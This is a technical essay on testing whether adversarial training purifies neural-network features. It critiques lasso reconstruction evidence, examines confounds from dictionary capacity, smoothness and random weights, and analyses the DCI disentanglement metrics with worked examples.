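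Rebuilding the same perturbations from clean-trained features would separate the two explanations. If the perturbations against clean-trained networks were denser in both dictionaries, the density would be a property of the perturbations, as the theory requires. If the order reversed in the clean-trained dictionary, each perturbation would be sparse in the features of the network it was made to fool.

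The dictionary consists of robust features because the theory's prediction concerns density in terms of the unknown true causes M, and robust features are the nearest available substitute. But using them assumes that they are close to the true causes, which the image reconstruction was supposed to establish. The perturbation result is consistent with the theory, but it does not independently confirm that the robust features are pure.

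### How much the weights change

To count as purification, adversarial training must also clean existing features rather than replace them with new ones that happen to rebuild images more sparsely. Allen-Zhu and Li examined this by comparing the weights of individual units before training, after clean training, and after adversarial training that started from the clean-trained weights. They measured the absolute value of the cosine between two weight vectors, which is 1 if the vectors lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles.

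Starting from the clean-trained weights keeps the units matched. Two networks trained separately could learn the same features in a different order, so comparing unit 5 of one with unit 5 of the other would be meaningless. In deeper layers, weights multiply the outputs of the layer below, so identical weights can represent different patterns if that layer changes. This is why the retraining described earlier proceeds layer by layer.

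Allen-Zhu and Li offer these measurements as support for the cosines given earlier, about 0.8 between clean-trained and robust weights and below 0.2 relative to the random start. An AlexNet first-layer filter has 363 weights, and two random vectors with that many entries have an average absolute cosine of about 0.04, so 0.8 is far too high to be a coincidence.

A cosine of 0.8 still leaves room for a large change. Suppose adversarial training removes only contamination, and the contamination is at right angles to the pure part. In a clean-trained feature of length 1, the pure part then has length 0.8 and the contamination has length 0.6, so the contamination accounts for 36% of the squared length. Yet if it is spread evenly over the 362 remaining dimensions of an AlexNet filter, it is only about 0.03 in each.

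The cosine does not show what changed in a feature. Turning a vector by 37 degrees in any direction gives a cosine of 0.8, whether the turn removes a mixture, adds one, or replaces one with another. In reading notes from December 2020, Li Haoyang called the step from these correlations to purification "a little shaky". The measurements count against the idea that adversarial training learns a wholly new set of features, but the argument that the surviving features became purer still relies on the reconstructions and visualizations.

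Some of the similarity may also come from the training procedure. Adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained weights may stay near them because gradient descent takes small steps, rather than because the clean-trained features were nearly right. Continuing clean training for the same number of steps would show how far the weights drift without attacks. Adversarially training a network from random weights and matching each unit to its closest counterpart in the clean-trained network would show whether robust training reaches similar features from a different starting point.

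Allen-Zhu and Li also label the attack inconsistently, as ℓ2(1, 0.5) in the caption of the figure with the correlations and as ℓ2(1, 0.25) in the description of the experiment. The difference does not affect the qualitative result, but anyone repeating the measurement would have to try both settings.

### Sparser reconstruction and lower accuracy

The features that rebuilt images more sparsely came from less accurate networks. One of these networks, a ResNet-34, misclassified 35.7% of unaltered images, almost six times its clean-trained counterpart's 6.1%.

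The two results are compatible because reconstruction and classification depend on different aspects of the image. Squared error counts every pixel value equally, so broad areas of colour and strong edges contribute most. A classifier may depend on a faint texture that hardly changes the error. A network that stops using such textures because an attacker can imitate them would lose accuracy, but its filters could become better suited to reconstructing the rest of the image. If so, the sparser reconstruction would reflect both which parts of the image the filters describe and how pure the filters are.

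There appears to be no published replication of the lasso comparison, on these networks or on others. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (Rojas Gomez, 2022) reports the nearest independent result. It trained generators to turn a network's features back into images, where features here means the activations an image produces inside the network rather than the weight vectors. Each generator mirrored the architecture of the network it inverted. Generators trained on robust features reconstructed images substantially better than those trained on standard features. The advantage held across the convolutional classifiers AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet, and on both CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet.

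This supports, with deeper architectures and a second dataset, the broader finding that adversarial training makes images easier to recover from a network. It does not test sparsity, because Rojas Gomez measured the quality of the image, not the number of features needed to produce it. The generator is itself a trained network that may combine all the activations in complicated ways, so even thoroughly mixed features could produce good images if a generator could learn to separate them.

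## What reconstruction quality owes to capacity

Features can reconstruct images well without being pure, because their number, span and smoothness also affect the reconstruction error. Training can change the span and smoothness even when the architecture stays the same. A sparser reconstruction is therefore good evidence of purity only if these other factors are equal.

### Mixing features leaves the regression error unchanged

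Without a penalty, the lasso is ordinary regression, and its error depends only on the features' span. Suppose y is the best code for an image with dictionary W. Now replace W with WA, where A is any invertible matrix, so that each new atom is a mixture of the old ones. The code A⁻¹y then gives

(WA)(A⁻¹y) = Wy

which is the same reconstruction with the same error. The argument also works in reverse, so neither dictionary can do better than the other. W could have one cause per atom and WA a thorough mixture of all of them, and their regression errors would be identical.

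If the atoms span the whole input space and can all be used at once, the reconstruction error is zero for every image. A set of 3,072 random vectors almost certainly spans the space of CIFAR-10 images, so even features that contain nothing learned from data can reconstruct any image exactly. The small regression errors that Allen-Zhu and Li report for adversarial perturbations therefore carry no information about purity.

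The L1 penalty is larger when atoms mix causes. Suppose 16 pure atoms at right angles are rotated so that each new atom contains all 16 causes in equal amounts, with varying signs. An image with a single cause needs one coefficient of 1 in the pure dictionary. In the mixed dictionary it needs 16 coefficients of 0.25 in absolute value, so its penalty is four times as large. This sensitivity to mixing is the main argument for using a lasso. It matters most when the penalty is strong, because the errors of two dictionaries with the same span converge as λ approaches zero.

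### Larger dictionaries

Adding atoms to a dictionary never raises the lowest reconstruction error achievable with a given number of atoms, because the original atoms are still available. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) point out in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals and Images* that every image has infinitely many exact codes when the dictionary spans the space and has more atoms than dimensions. Each extra atom gives the lasso more codes to search.

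Adding atoms improves reconstruction, though slowly, even if the extra atoms don't mean anything. For example, an image patch of 11 × 11 pixels in three colours has 363 entries. If atoms point in random directions, the best of 64 atoms typically captures about 2% of the patch's squared length, and the best of 64,000 captures about 5%.

The sparsity level can exaggerate such improvements because it divides by the number of atoms. Doubling a dictionary's size by adding atoms that the lasso never uses would reduce a level of 4.05% to about 2% without changing any reconstruction.

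A dictionary of 3,136 atoms that had memorised the test images could reconstruct each one from a single atom, a sparsity level of 0.03%. Testing it on new images would reveal the memorisation, because one atom would no longer be enough. AlexNet's first layer is too small to memorise 100 CIFAR-10 images this way, since its 64 filters contain 23,232 weights and the images contain 307,200 pixel values.

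Filters can still store combinations of causes that occur often, which also makes codes sparser without making atoms purer. Suppose that, of all images containing cause A or cause B, 80% contain both in equal amounts, 10% only A and 10% only B. A pure dictionary with one atom for each cause needs 1.8 atoms per image on average. A mixed dictionary has the atoms A + B and A − B, neither of which corresponds to a single cause. It needs one atom for the common combination and two for either cause alone, an average of 1.2 per image.

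This cannot happen much in Allen-Zhu and Li's theoretical model, which assumes that the causes occur independently. With 55 of 3,072 causes active, a particular second cause accompanies the first less than 2% of the time, so an atom that combines the two is rarely useful. But the parts of a photograph often occur together. The link between sparse codes and pure features therefore depends on the causes being independent as well as sparse.

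### When a sparse code is unique

An overcomplete dictionary can still give an image a unique sparse code if its atoms do not resemble one another too closely. The usual measure of resemblance is mutual coherence, μ, the largest absolute inner product between any two different atoms after scaling all atoms to length 1. Papyan, Sulam and Elad (2017), in *Working Locally Thinking Globally*, review the standard condition. A code that rebuilds an input exactly with k atoms is the unique sparsest code if

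k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

With μ = 0.1 the right-hand side is 5.5, so the condition covers codes of up to five atoms.

The proof starts from the smallest number of atoms that can cancel one another. Suppose p atoms, each with a non-zero coefficient, add up to zero. Scale the coefficients so that the largest in magnitude is 1. The other p − 1 atoms must cancel this one, but each has an inner product with it of at most μ in magnitude and a coefficient of at most 1 in magnitude. So (p − 1)μ must be at least 1, and p must be at least 1 + 1/μ, which is 11 when μ = 0.1.

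Suppose two different codes rebuild the same image exactly, and one of them uses five atoms. Subtracting one code from the other gives a combination of atoms that adds up to zero. Such a combination must involve at least 11 atoms, so the second code must use at least six. Under the same condition, minimising the L1 norm finds the sparsest code without a search through combinations of atoms. Donoho and Elad (2003) studied this use of the L1 norm for dictionaries with overlapping atoms in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*.

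The reconstructions from AlexNet's filters are far outside this guarantee. Even the sparsest set used about 14 atoms per image, which would require a coherence below 0.037. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the correlation between most pairs of different units as small, with 0.2 as an example. If 0.2 were the largest correlation in the layer, the guarantee would cover only two atoms, and a single pair of more similar filters would raise the coherence.

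Convolution makes the condition even harder to satisfy, because shifted copies of a filter overlap. Papyan and colleagues show that for a one-dimensional signal with many filters of n entries, applied at every position, the coherence is at least about 1/√(2n). For n = 121 this is 0.064, so the condition allows at most eight atoms for the whole signal, however long it is. They call such bounds nearly useless for convolutional dictionaries and instead limit the number of atoms in the densest neighbourhood, so that a longer signal can use more atoms in total.

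The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a 14-atom code may well be unique, but this is not guaranteed. The lasso may be returning one of several codes that are about equally good. Even a unique code would not show that the atoms are pure. About 3,000 random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a coherence of roughly 0.1, so an image built from five of them has a unique sparse code even though the atoms correspond to nothing in the world.

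### Smooth features

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so most of the image's energy (its squared length) lies at low spatial frequencies, in broad patterns that change slowly across the image. Since the lasso measures squared error, a dictionary of smooth atoms has an advantage on photographs whatever its atoms represent.

Suppose an image of length 1 consists of a single smooth pattern. An atom that matches the pattern rebuilds the image perfectly. Another atom of length 1 contains 0.8 of the pattern and 0.6 of fine grain at right angles to it. Alone, this atom leaves a squared error of at least 0.36, and the lasso has to add more atoms to cancel the grain. The arithmetic is the same for a dense mixture, so a sparsity-error curve cannot show whether an atom contains many faint causes or only fine grain.

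Robust features may well be smoother than clean-trained ones, but the evidence is indirect. Allen-Zhu and Li cite frequency-based analysis of robustness which suggests that adversarial training may prevent a network from learning the high-frequency signals in an image. They also mention that some researchers penalise high-frequency noise when visualising deep units, because pictures from clean-trained networks are otherwise hard to read. Allen-Zhu and Li got readable pictures from robust networks without this penalty. The blurry perturbations that fool robust networks are also consistent with smoother features. None of this measures the filters used in the lasso. A Fourier transform, which separates each filter into its frequencies, would compare them directly.

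Purification could also make filters smoother. A mixture of thousands of causes with random signs looks much like noise, so removing it would leave a smoother filter, and both explanations would then describe the same change. They differ on smooth filters that combine several causes. For example, a broad colour patch that responds to sky, water and blue cars could rebuild photographs efficiently and still be impure.

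### How much of its input a layer preserves

In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured reconstruction without any sparsity penalty. They studied nine image classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG16 and two ResNets. For each convolutional layer, they took one input patch from each of 40,000 images. They passed these patches through the layer's weights, normalisation and activation function, then used least squares to fit a linear decoder that rebuilds the patches from the layer's output. They tested the decoder on patches from another 8,000 images.

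Their score, recoverability, is the share of the variance in the test patches that the decoder reconstructs, with 1 meaning perfect reconstruction. They compared three versions of every layer: one with its pretrained weights, one with random weights, and one trained together with the decoder to reconstruct the layer's input. All three received the same patches, so the scores reflect the layer being tested and not the layers below it.

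In seven of the nine networks, the first pretrained layer allowed almost perfect reconstruction, while the last layer with filters larger than one pixel had a recoverability of only 0.1 to 0.4. Layers trained for reconstruction scored higher than the other two versions in almost every case, so a layer of the same width could usually have preserved more information.

The best predictor of recoverability was how much a layer has to compress its input. Spiridonov and colleagues measured this effective compression as the number of principal components needed to hold 98% of the input patches' variance, divided by the number of output channels. They counted components because patches often vary along only a few directions, which can make raw input size misleading. The rank correlation between effective compression and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across the networks with enough layers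 to analyse.

Four layers in ResNet-50 illustrate the difference between the two ratios. All four reduce 1,152 input values to 128 channels, but their recoverability was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38. Their effective compression was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, respectively, so the layer whose inputs were easiest to compress had by far the best reconstruction.

Classification training usually made reconstruction slightly worse. Spiridonov and colleagues added four networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, for a total of 13. In 10 of the 13, the pretrained layers had lower average recoverability than random ones. To find out why, they copied one property at a time from the pretrained weights to the random weights.

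Two of these properties come from the singular value decomposition, which breaks a weight matrix into directions (the singular vectors) and the amounts by which the matrix stretches each one (the spectrum). A third property is activation sparsity, which they matched by shifting the random layer's thresholds until each channel was active as often as its pretrained counterpart. The table gives average changes in recoverability relative to random weights.

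| Network | All pretrained weights | Singular vectors only | Spectrum only | Activation sparsity only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | −0.029 | +0.029 | −0.025 | −0.068 |
| ResNet-50 | −0.003 | +0.035 | −0.021 | −0.022 |
| AlexNet | −0.103 | −0.021 | −0.020 | −0.089 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | +0.039 | +0.079 | −0.018 | −0.031 |

Copying the singular vectors raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks, while copying the spectrum or the activation sparsity lowered it in all 13. These effects can cancel out, as in ResNet-50, where the overall difference between pretrained and random weights is almost zero. No single property explained this difference in every network. The effect sizes also depend somewhat on the decoder, and Spiridonov and colleagues treat differences below about 0.01 as too small to interpret.

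These results don't apply directly to a lasso on the weights. A linear decoder can undo any invertible mixing of a layer's linear outputs, so without the activation function, recoverability would depend only on the span of the weight vectors and could not measure purity. The activation function discards negative values, which makes the spectrum and the thresholds matter too. In AlexNet, matching the activation sparsity accounted for 87% of the squared difference between pretrained and random layers. The lasso doesn't use the thresholds, so activation sparsity could not affect a sparsity-error curve.

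The spectrum can affect the curve in a different way. It describes how unevenly the weight vectors cover the space of inputs. Directions they cover weakly need larger coefficients, which the lasso penalises. The study included no adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't show whether this effect would favour robust or clean-trained features.

The study shows that random layers can preserve their inputs as well as trained ones, or better, so good reconstruction is not in itself a sign that a layer has learned meaningful features. If clean-trained features gave sparser reconstructions than random ones in a lasso, greater capacity would also be an unlikely reason, since classification training tends to reduce how much of its input a layer preserves.

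Another calculation supports the concern about smoothness. Spiridonov and colleagues modelled the input patches of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian data, which let them compute exactly how much information a noisy output carries about the input. In one layer, the pretrained filters carried 206 bits and random filters carried 261. In two deeper layers the pretrained filters also carried less information, yet at low noise they gave better reconstructions than the random ones. Squared error is lower when a layer preserves the directions in which inputs vary most, and for image patches these are largely the smooth ones.

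### Reconstruction from random weights

Researchers had noticed much earlier that a good result may owe little to the learned dictionary. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) separated training, which produces the dictionary, from encoding, which turns an image into coefficients. Earlier work had usually combined the two. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 atoms from 6 × 6 colour patches in several ways, encoded CIFAR-10 images with each dictionary, and trained a linear classifier on the codes.

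With a lasso as the encoder, a dictionary of random noise gave 74.0% accuracy in cross-validation, a dictionary of random patches from the training images gave 76.6%, and the learned dictionaries gave between 76.5% and 79.0%. Dictionary size mattered at least as much as learning. On the test set, with a simple threshold as the encoder, random patches came within one percentage point of the best learned dictionary of the same size, and enlarging one of the learned dictionaries to 6,000 atoms raised its accuracy by about two points.

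Coates and Ng concluded that a dictionary mainly needs to cover the regions where inputs occur, so that a few atoms are close to any input. Random patches do this without being pure. Each patch contains whatever was at one spot in a photograph, so a dictionary of them is a smaller-scale version of the memorising dictionary.

Two differences limit how far this result applies to the purity test. Coates and Ng measured classification accuracy, not reconstruction error. Their dictionaries also had about 15 times as many atoms as a patch has dimensions, while AlexNet's first-layer dictionary has at most a third more atoms than the image has dimensions. Coates and Ng expected learning to matter more in small dictionaries, which have fewer atoms to cover the input space.

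*A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (He, Wang and Hopcroft, 2016) reconstructs photographs from the activations they produce in a single layer of VGG-19, a deep image classifier. The method starts from white noise and adjusts the pixels until the new image produces nearly the same activations. The network gave better reconstructions with random weights than with trained ones. For one deep layer, 100 adjustment steps with random weights gave a better picture than 2,000 with trained weights.

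The main network that He and colleagues used was not entirely random. For each layer, they drew several sets of random weights and kept the set that best reconstructed a reference picture of a monkey. Random weights without this selection also gave lower reconstruction error than the trained network, so the selection does not explain the result. They attribute the quality of the reconstructions mainly to the network's structure. *Flexible Prior Distributions for Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports a similar finding for networks that generate images. In a search for inputs that would make a generator with completely random weights reproduce given pictures, the error quickly fell to a low value.

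Training for classification can also discard information that reconstruction needs. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained decoders to rebuild images from the activations of an ImageNet-trained AlexNet. When they trained the AlexNet layers for reconstruction as well, the error for the higher layers fell greatly. The error for the first layer was still fairly high, which they attributed to that layer sampling the image only every four pixels and then pooling the results. The error fell considerably when they removed the four-pixel step.

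A better reconstruction may be less useful for the network's own task. Schneider and Vlachos (2020), in *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, rebuilt pictures of clothing from the last layer of a small classifier and from a network of the same design trained only to reconstruct. The classifier's reconstructions had more than three times the error, but new classifiers trained on them reached 89% accuracy, compared with 83% for those trained on the more faithful reconstructions. The original classifier had lost details such as exact shades of grey but kept the shapes that distinguish types of clothing.

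All these experiments rebuild images from activations, usually with a powerful decoder or a long search, and none limits the number of features. They show that image quality alone is a poor guide to what a network has learned, but they do not show whether sparsity is a better guide.

### What the original comparison already controls for

Allen-Zhu and Li compared layers of the same architecture, so a larger dictionary cannot explain the advantage of the robust features. Their comparison is therefore less open to the capacity explanation than a test of image quality would have been.

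They also compared sparsity, not just error. The experiments with random networks do not contradict such a result, because a random layer may preserve nearly everything about an image even if rebuilding the image from it takes very many atoms.

The comparison with random features is a third protection, but a weaker one against the effects of smoothness. Random filters look like white noise, with as much fine detail as broad structure, so any training that made filters smoother would improve on them. Even trained features that were thorough mixtures could therefore outperform random ones.

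The original design therefore rules out the number of atoms as an explanation, and the regression check makes a difference in span unlikely. Differences in the atoms' lengths, coherence, spectrum or smoothness remain possible explanations, since adversarial training could change all of these. Another possibility is that the atoms store common combinations of causes.

### Controls that would separate purity from capacity

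Scaling the atoms to length 1 and refitting the coefficients, as described earlier, would remove the effect of uneven lengths and reduce the effect of shrinkage.

The invariance of regression suggests a more informative control. If the 64 filters of a layer are the columns of a matrix W, and R is a random rotation, then the new filters WR have the same span, the same spectrum and the same total energy at every frequency. Only the individual directions change. If the robust filters kept their advantage after both they and the clean-trained filters were rotated this way, the advantage would come from span, spectrum or smoothness. If it disappeared, it would depend on the individual features, as the purity explanation requires.

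One could also test spectrum and smoothness separately. To test the spectrum, one could combine the singular vectors of the clean-trained filters with the spectrum of the robust ones, using the method of Spiridonov and colleagues, and see how far the curve moves towards the robust curve. To test smoothness, one could blur the clean-trained filters until their average frequency content matched that of the robust filters. Alternatively, one could whiten the images, as Coates and Ng did with their patches. Whitening spreads the images' energy evenly over all frequencies and so removes the advantage of smooth atoms.

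Two further dictionaries would make the curves easier to interpret. One is the fitted dictionary that the original experiment lacked, with 64 filters learned from photographs by an algorithm such as the one Aharon, Elad and colleagues describe in *K-SVD*. The other would consist of 64 patches cut at random from training images. These patches are smooth like photographs but not pure. If they rebuilt images as sparsely as the robust filters, purity would not be needed to explain the original result.

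Even with all these controls, a lasso on photographs could not distinguish a pure feature from a common combination of causes, because nobody knows the true causes. With artificial data, an experimenter can choose the causes M, generate images from them, train a clean and a robust network, and compute how much of each cause every feature contains. The experimenter can then compare the sparsity-error curves with the actual purity of the features.

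The choice of causes can also help distinguish between the explanations. If the causes are fine-grained patterns, smooth features are at a disadvantage, and only features that match the causes should give sparse codes. If some causes usually occur together, the experiment can show whether adversarial training produces features for the separate causes or for the combination, and which gives the sparser curve.

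## Sparse regression from activations to known factors

Sparse decoding fits a lasso that predicts known factors from a layer's activations. The factors are known because the experimenter generates the images. For pictures of a teapot, they might be its colour and the camera angle. The lasso's nonzero weights show which units encode each factor.

*A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) turned the pattern of regression weights into scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). Until then, researchers had mostly judged by eye whether a network had separated the factors behind its data.

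### From regression weights to scores

Suppose a layer has L units and the data have K factors. Eastwood and Williams scale all activations and factors to mean 0 and variance 1, which makes the weights comparable, and fit one lasso per factor. They choose the penalty that gives the lowest prediction error on a separate set of images. The importance of unit i for factor j is the absolute value of its weight:

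R_ij = |W_ij|

The matrix R has a row for each unit and a column for each factor. Dividing a row by its total gives the share of the unit's importance that belongs to each factor, and disentanglement is one minus the entropy of these shares:

P_ij = R_ij / (R_i1 + … + R_iK)
D_i = 1 − H_K(P_i), where H_K(P_i) = −Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij

The entropy is 0 when one factor has the whole share and 1 when all factors have equal shares. With two factors, the scores are:

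| Importances of one unit | Entropy | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

A unit therefore loses almost half its score when a tenth of its importance goes to a second factor. The layer's score is the average of its units' scores, weighted by their row totals, so unused units hardly affect it.

Completeness applies the same calculation to the columns, with logarithms to base L. It is 1 if a single unit carries the factor and 0 if all units contribute equally. A layer can have one property without the other. If two units both copy the teapot's redness, each is perfectly disentangled, but the completeness score for redness is below 1 because two units carry it.

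Informativeness is the error in predicting the factors. In the original framework a lower value is better, while later versions subtract the error from 1.

### Rotating two pure units

Take two independent factors f₁ and f₂ with variance 1, and two units that each copy one of them. Disentanglement, completeness and prediction are all perfect. Now rotate the units by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example from Shi and colleagues:

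u₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and u₂ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

A linear decoder can still recover both factors exactly:

f₁ = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and f₂ = (u₁ − u₂)/√2

The prediction error is still zero, but all four importances are now 0.71, and disentanglement and completeness both fall from 1 to 0.

The lasso's error changes much less. With λ = 0.2 and the squared error averaged over images, it is 0.01 for the pure units and 0.02 for the rotated ones. The entropy is sensitive to even small rotations, and turning the units by only 10 degrees lowers disentanglement to 0.39.

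Eastwood and Williams point out a case in which the low score would be unfair. If the images depend linearly on factors whose distribution is spherically symmetric, such as independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, rotating the factors does not change the distribution of the images. No training method could then recover the original axes from the images alone. Informativeness remains valid, but disentanglement and completeness depend on an arbitrary rotation.

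### Scores for four models of a teapot

Eastwood and Williams tested the framework on 200,000 rendered images of a teapot that varied in five independent factors: azimuth (the horizontal viewing angle), elevation, and the amounts of red, green and blue. They used four methods to summarise each image with ten units. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the images vary most. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, and a β-VAE is a VAE whose training more strongly encourages its units to be independent. InfoGAN is an image generator trained so that some of its inputs can be recovered from the images it produces.

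Besides the lasso, they used random forests, which average many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. A unit's importance is then the share of the trees' splits that use it. In the table, always guessing the average would give an error of 1.

| Method | Disentanglement, lasso | Completeness, lasso | Error, lasso | Disentanglement, forest | Completeness, forest | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
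| PCA | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| VAE | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| β-VAE | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| InfoGAN | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

InfoGAN had the lowest error with the lasso, and the VAE had the lowest with the forest. The VAE's units contained more information about the factors, but much of it was not linearly decodable. The VAE's error for azimuth fell from 0.61 with the lasso to 0.14 with the forest.

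Azimuth also shows that low completeness need not mean impurity. An angle wraps around, so a smooth encoding needs at least two units, such as its sine and cosine. Two of InfoGAN's units resembled these functions. An ideal encoding of this kind, with equal weight on two of ten units, would have a completeness of only 0.70.

### Explicitness and size

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, added two scores to the framework. Explicitness measures how easily a decoder can extract the factors. To compute it, they train decoders of increasing capacity, from κ₁ to κ_T, and plot each decoder's error against its capacity. Capacity here belongs to the decoder, for instance the depth of its trees, and not to the layer's features. If A is the area between this curve and the lowest error the layer allows, then

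E = 1 − A / (½(κ_T − κ₁)(ℓ_b − ℓ*))

where ℓ_b is the error of a baseline that ignores the activations and ℓ* is the best possible error. Suppose capacity runs from 0 to 4, with a baseline error of 1 and a best possible error of 0. If the error is 0 from the start, E is 1. If it falls in a straight line and reaches 0 at capacity 2, the area is 1 and E is 0.5. If it reaches 0 only at capacity 4, E is 0.

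A layer with no information about the factors would also have an explicitness of 1, since extra capacity would not reduce the error. The score therefore means little without informativeness. Size is the number of factors divided by the number of units, K/L, so a layer with ten times as many units as factors has a size of 0.1.

Eastwood and colleagues tested the scores on MPI3D-Real, a dataset of about a million photographs of a robot arm holding objects, with seven known factors. They scored trained networks, the raw pixels, and two artificial layers made from the true factor values, one with added noise and one with all the factors mixed linearly. The decoders in this table are small neural networks, except in the column for forests.

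| Representation | Disentanglement | Disentanglement, forest | Informativeness | Explicitness | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy factors | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.0 |
| Linearly mixed factors | 0.13 | 0.17 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| VAE | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.7 |
| β-VAE | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Raw pixels | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.001 |

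The linearly mixed factors repeat the rotation example with seven factors. Their informativeness and explicitness are perfect, but their disentanglement is close to the bottom of the scale. The β-VAE scores three times as high as the VAE on disentanglement and slightly lower on informativeness. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar pattern on dSprites, a set of simple artificial shapes, and concludes that the β-VAE's extra pressure mainly reorganises information.

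Larger layers were easier to decode. An autoencoder with 5 units had an informativeness of 0.75 and an explicitness of 0.74, compared with 1.0 and 0.93 for one with 500 units. A linear decoder has more weights when the layer has more units, so some of this gain comes from the decoder.

Explicitness also predicted how well simple decoders did on 14 further tasks. Across 30 networks, linear decoders' performance had a correlation of 0.96 with explicitness and 0.15 with disentanglement. The choice of tasks partly explains this difference. The decoders had to predict either weighted sums of the factors or whether a factor was above its median. Linear decoders can do this equally well before and after the activations are rotated, so purity gives them little advantage.

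### Penalties, regressors and dense mixtures

The disentanglement score depends on the regressor as well as the layer. The raw pixels in the table scored 0.22 with one regressor and 0.84 with another. The higher score is about twice the β-VAE's best, even though raw pixels involve no training. The high score could arise because a decision tree splits on one input at a time, and a single pixel may be enough to identify a factor such as the background colour.

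The lasso penalty also matters, especially for the dense mixtures that Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to clean training. Suppose there are 363 independent factors and 363 orthogonal units. Each unit carries 0.8 of its own factor and about 0.03 of every other, the same proportions as in the earlier example of a contaminated AlexNet filter. Without a penalty, the small weights in each row add up to 11.4, far more than the main weight of 0.8, so disentanglement is only about 0.03. A lasso with a threshold of 0.04 removes all the small weights and raises disentanglement to 1.

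The units have not changed, and neither score describes them well. Choosing the penalty by prediction error helps with many images, because removing the small weights raises the squared error from 0 to 0.36. With few images or noisy activations, a stronger penalty may predict better, and the contamination would then disappear from the score.

*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy itself. It argues that a unit should score highly if it reflects one factor well and all the others equally poorly, and constructs a representation of this kind that scores only 0.6 under the framework. A contaminated unit fits that description, so the objection applies directly to using the score to test feature purification. Using squared weights as importances would raise the unpenalised score in the example from 0.03 to 0.53.

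Many researchers have replaced the lasso. The thesis *Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) reports that the scores depended heavily on the strength of the lasso penalty. It used ordinary linear regression instead, and measured a unit's importance by how much shuffling the unit's values between images worsened the prediction. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (2025) and *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) both use gradient-boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another to correct the remaining error. Trees also have settings to choose, and *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) reports that the scores are highly sensitive to tree depth.

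### Correlated factors

Correlation between factors can make pure units look mixed. Suppose an object's apparent size and its closeness to the camera have a correlation of 0.9. One unit carries size and another carries closeness, each with independent noise of variance 0.1. The closeness unit has no separate information about size, but it helps to average out the noise in the size unit. The best linear prediction is

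size ≈ 0.725a₁ + 0.225a₂

and the prediction of closeness mirrors it. Disentanglement is therefore 0.21 for both units, although it would be 1 if the factors were uncorrelated. Removing the smaller weight would take a threshold of about 0.43, which would leave the correct unit with little more than half the weight it would have on its own.

The lasso can also choose unstably between units that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two units have a correlation of 0.99 because the factors they carry usually occur together. In one sample, the first unit's factor has a correlation of 0.95 with that unit and 0.94 with the second. With a threshold of 0.1, the lasso gives the first unit a weight of 0.85. The second unit's correlation with the remainder of the factor is then 0.94 − 0.99 × 0.85 = 0.0985, just below the threshold, so its weight is zero.

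If the second factor's correlations are the reverse, 0.94 with the first unit and 0.95 with the second, each factor has its own unit and disentanglement is 1. In another sample, those two values might be swapped. The lasso then selects the first unit for both factors, and disentanglement falls to 0, although each correlation has changed by only 0.01. Repeating the regression on random subsets of the images would reveal this instability.

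Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, studied such failures by computing artificial activations directly from known factors. They trained no network, so any wrong score came from the measure. When factors were correlated and units mixed them linearly, the disentanglement score fell close to zero, so it could not distinguish a mixed layer from one with no information about the factors. For correlated factors, they recommend the share of variance that a regression explains. That measure is more stable, but it is the same for pure and rotated units, so it cannot show whether units are pure.

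Other evidence is more favourable. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) cites work by Träuble and colleagues in which DCI detected that a network had entangled two correlated factors, while most other scores did not. Sparse regression can also help a network learn separate factors. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) trains features together with lasso decoders for many tasks, which favours sets of features from which each task needs only a few. As the factors in a set of rendered shapes became more correlated, these features stayed better disentangled than features trained with a penalty on squared weights and then separated statistically.

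### Missing factors and surplus units

A layer can be perfectly disentangled and still omit most of the factors. Joshi and colleagues proved that, if the factors are independent and each remaining unit encodes one of them, disentanglement and completeness approach 1 as the number of images grows, however many factors are missing. No unit is important for predicting a missing factor, so that factor drops out of both averages, and only informativeness shows the loss. In one of their simulations, however, disentanglement declined as factors disappeared, probably because tree-based importances often add up to 1 for every factor, even one that the decoder can only guess.

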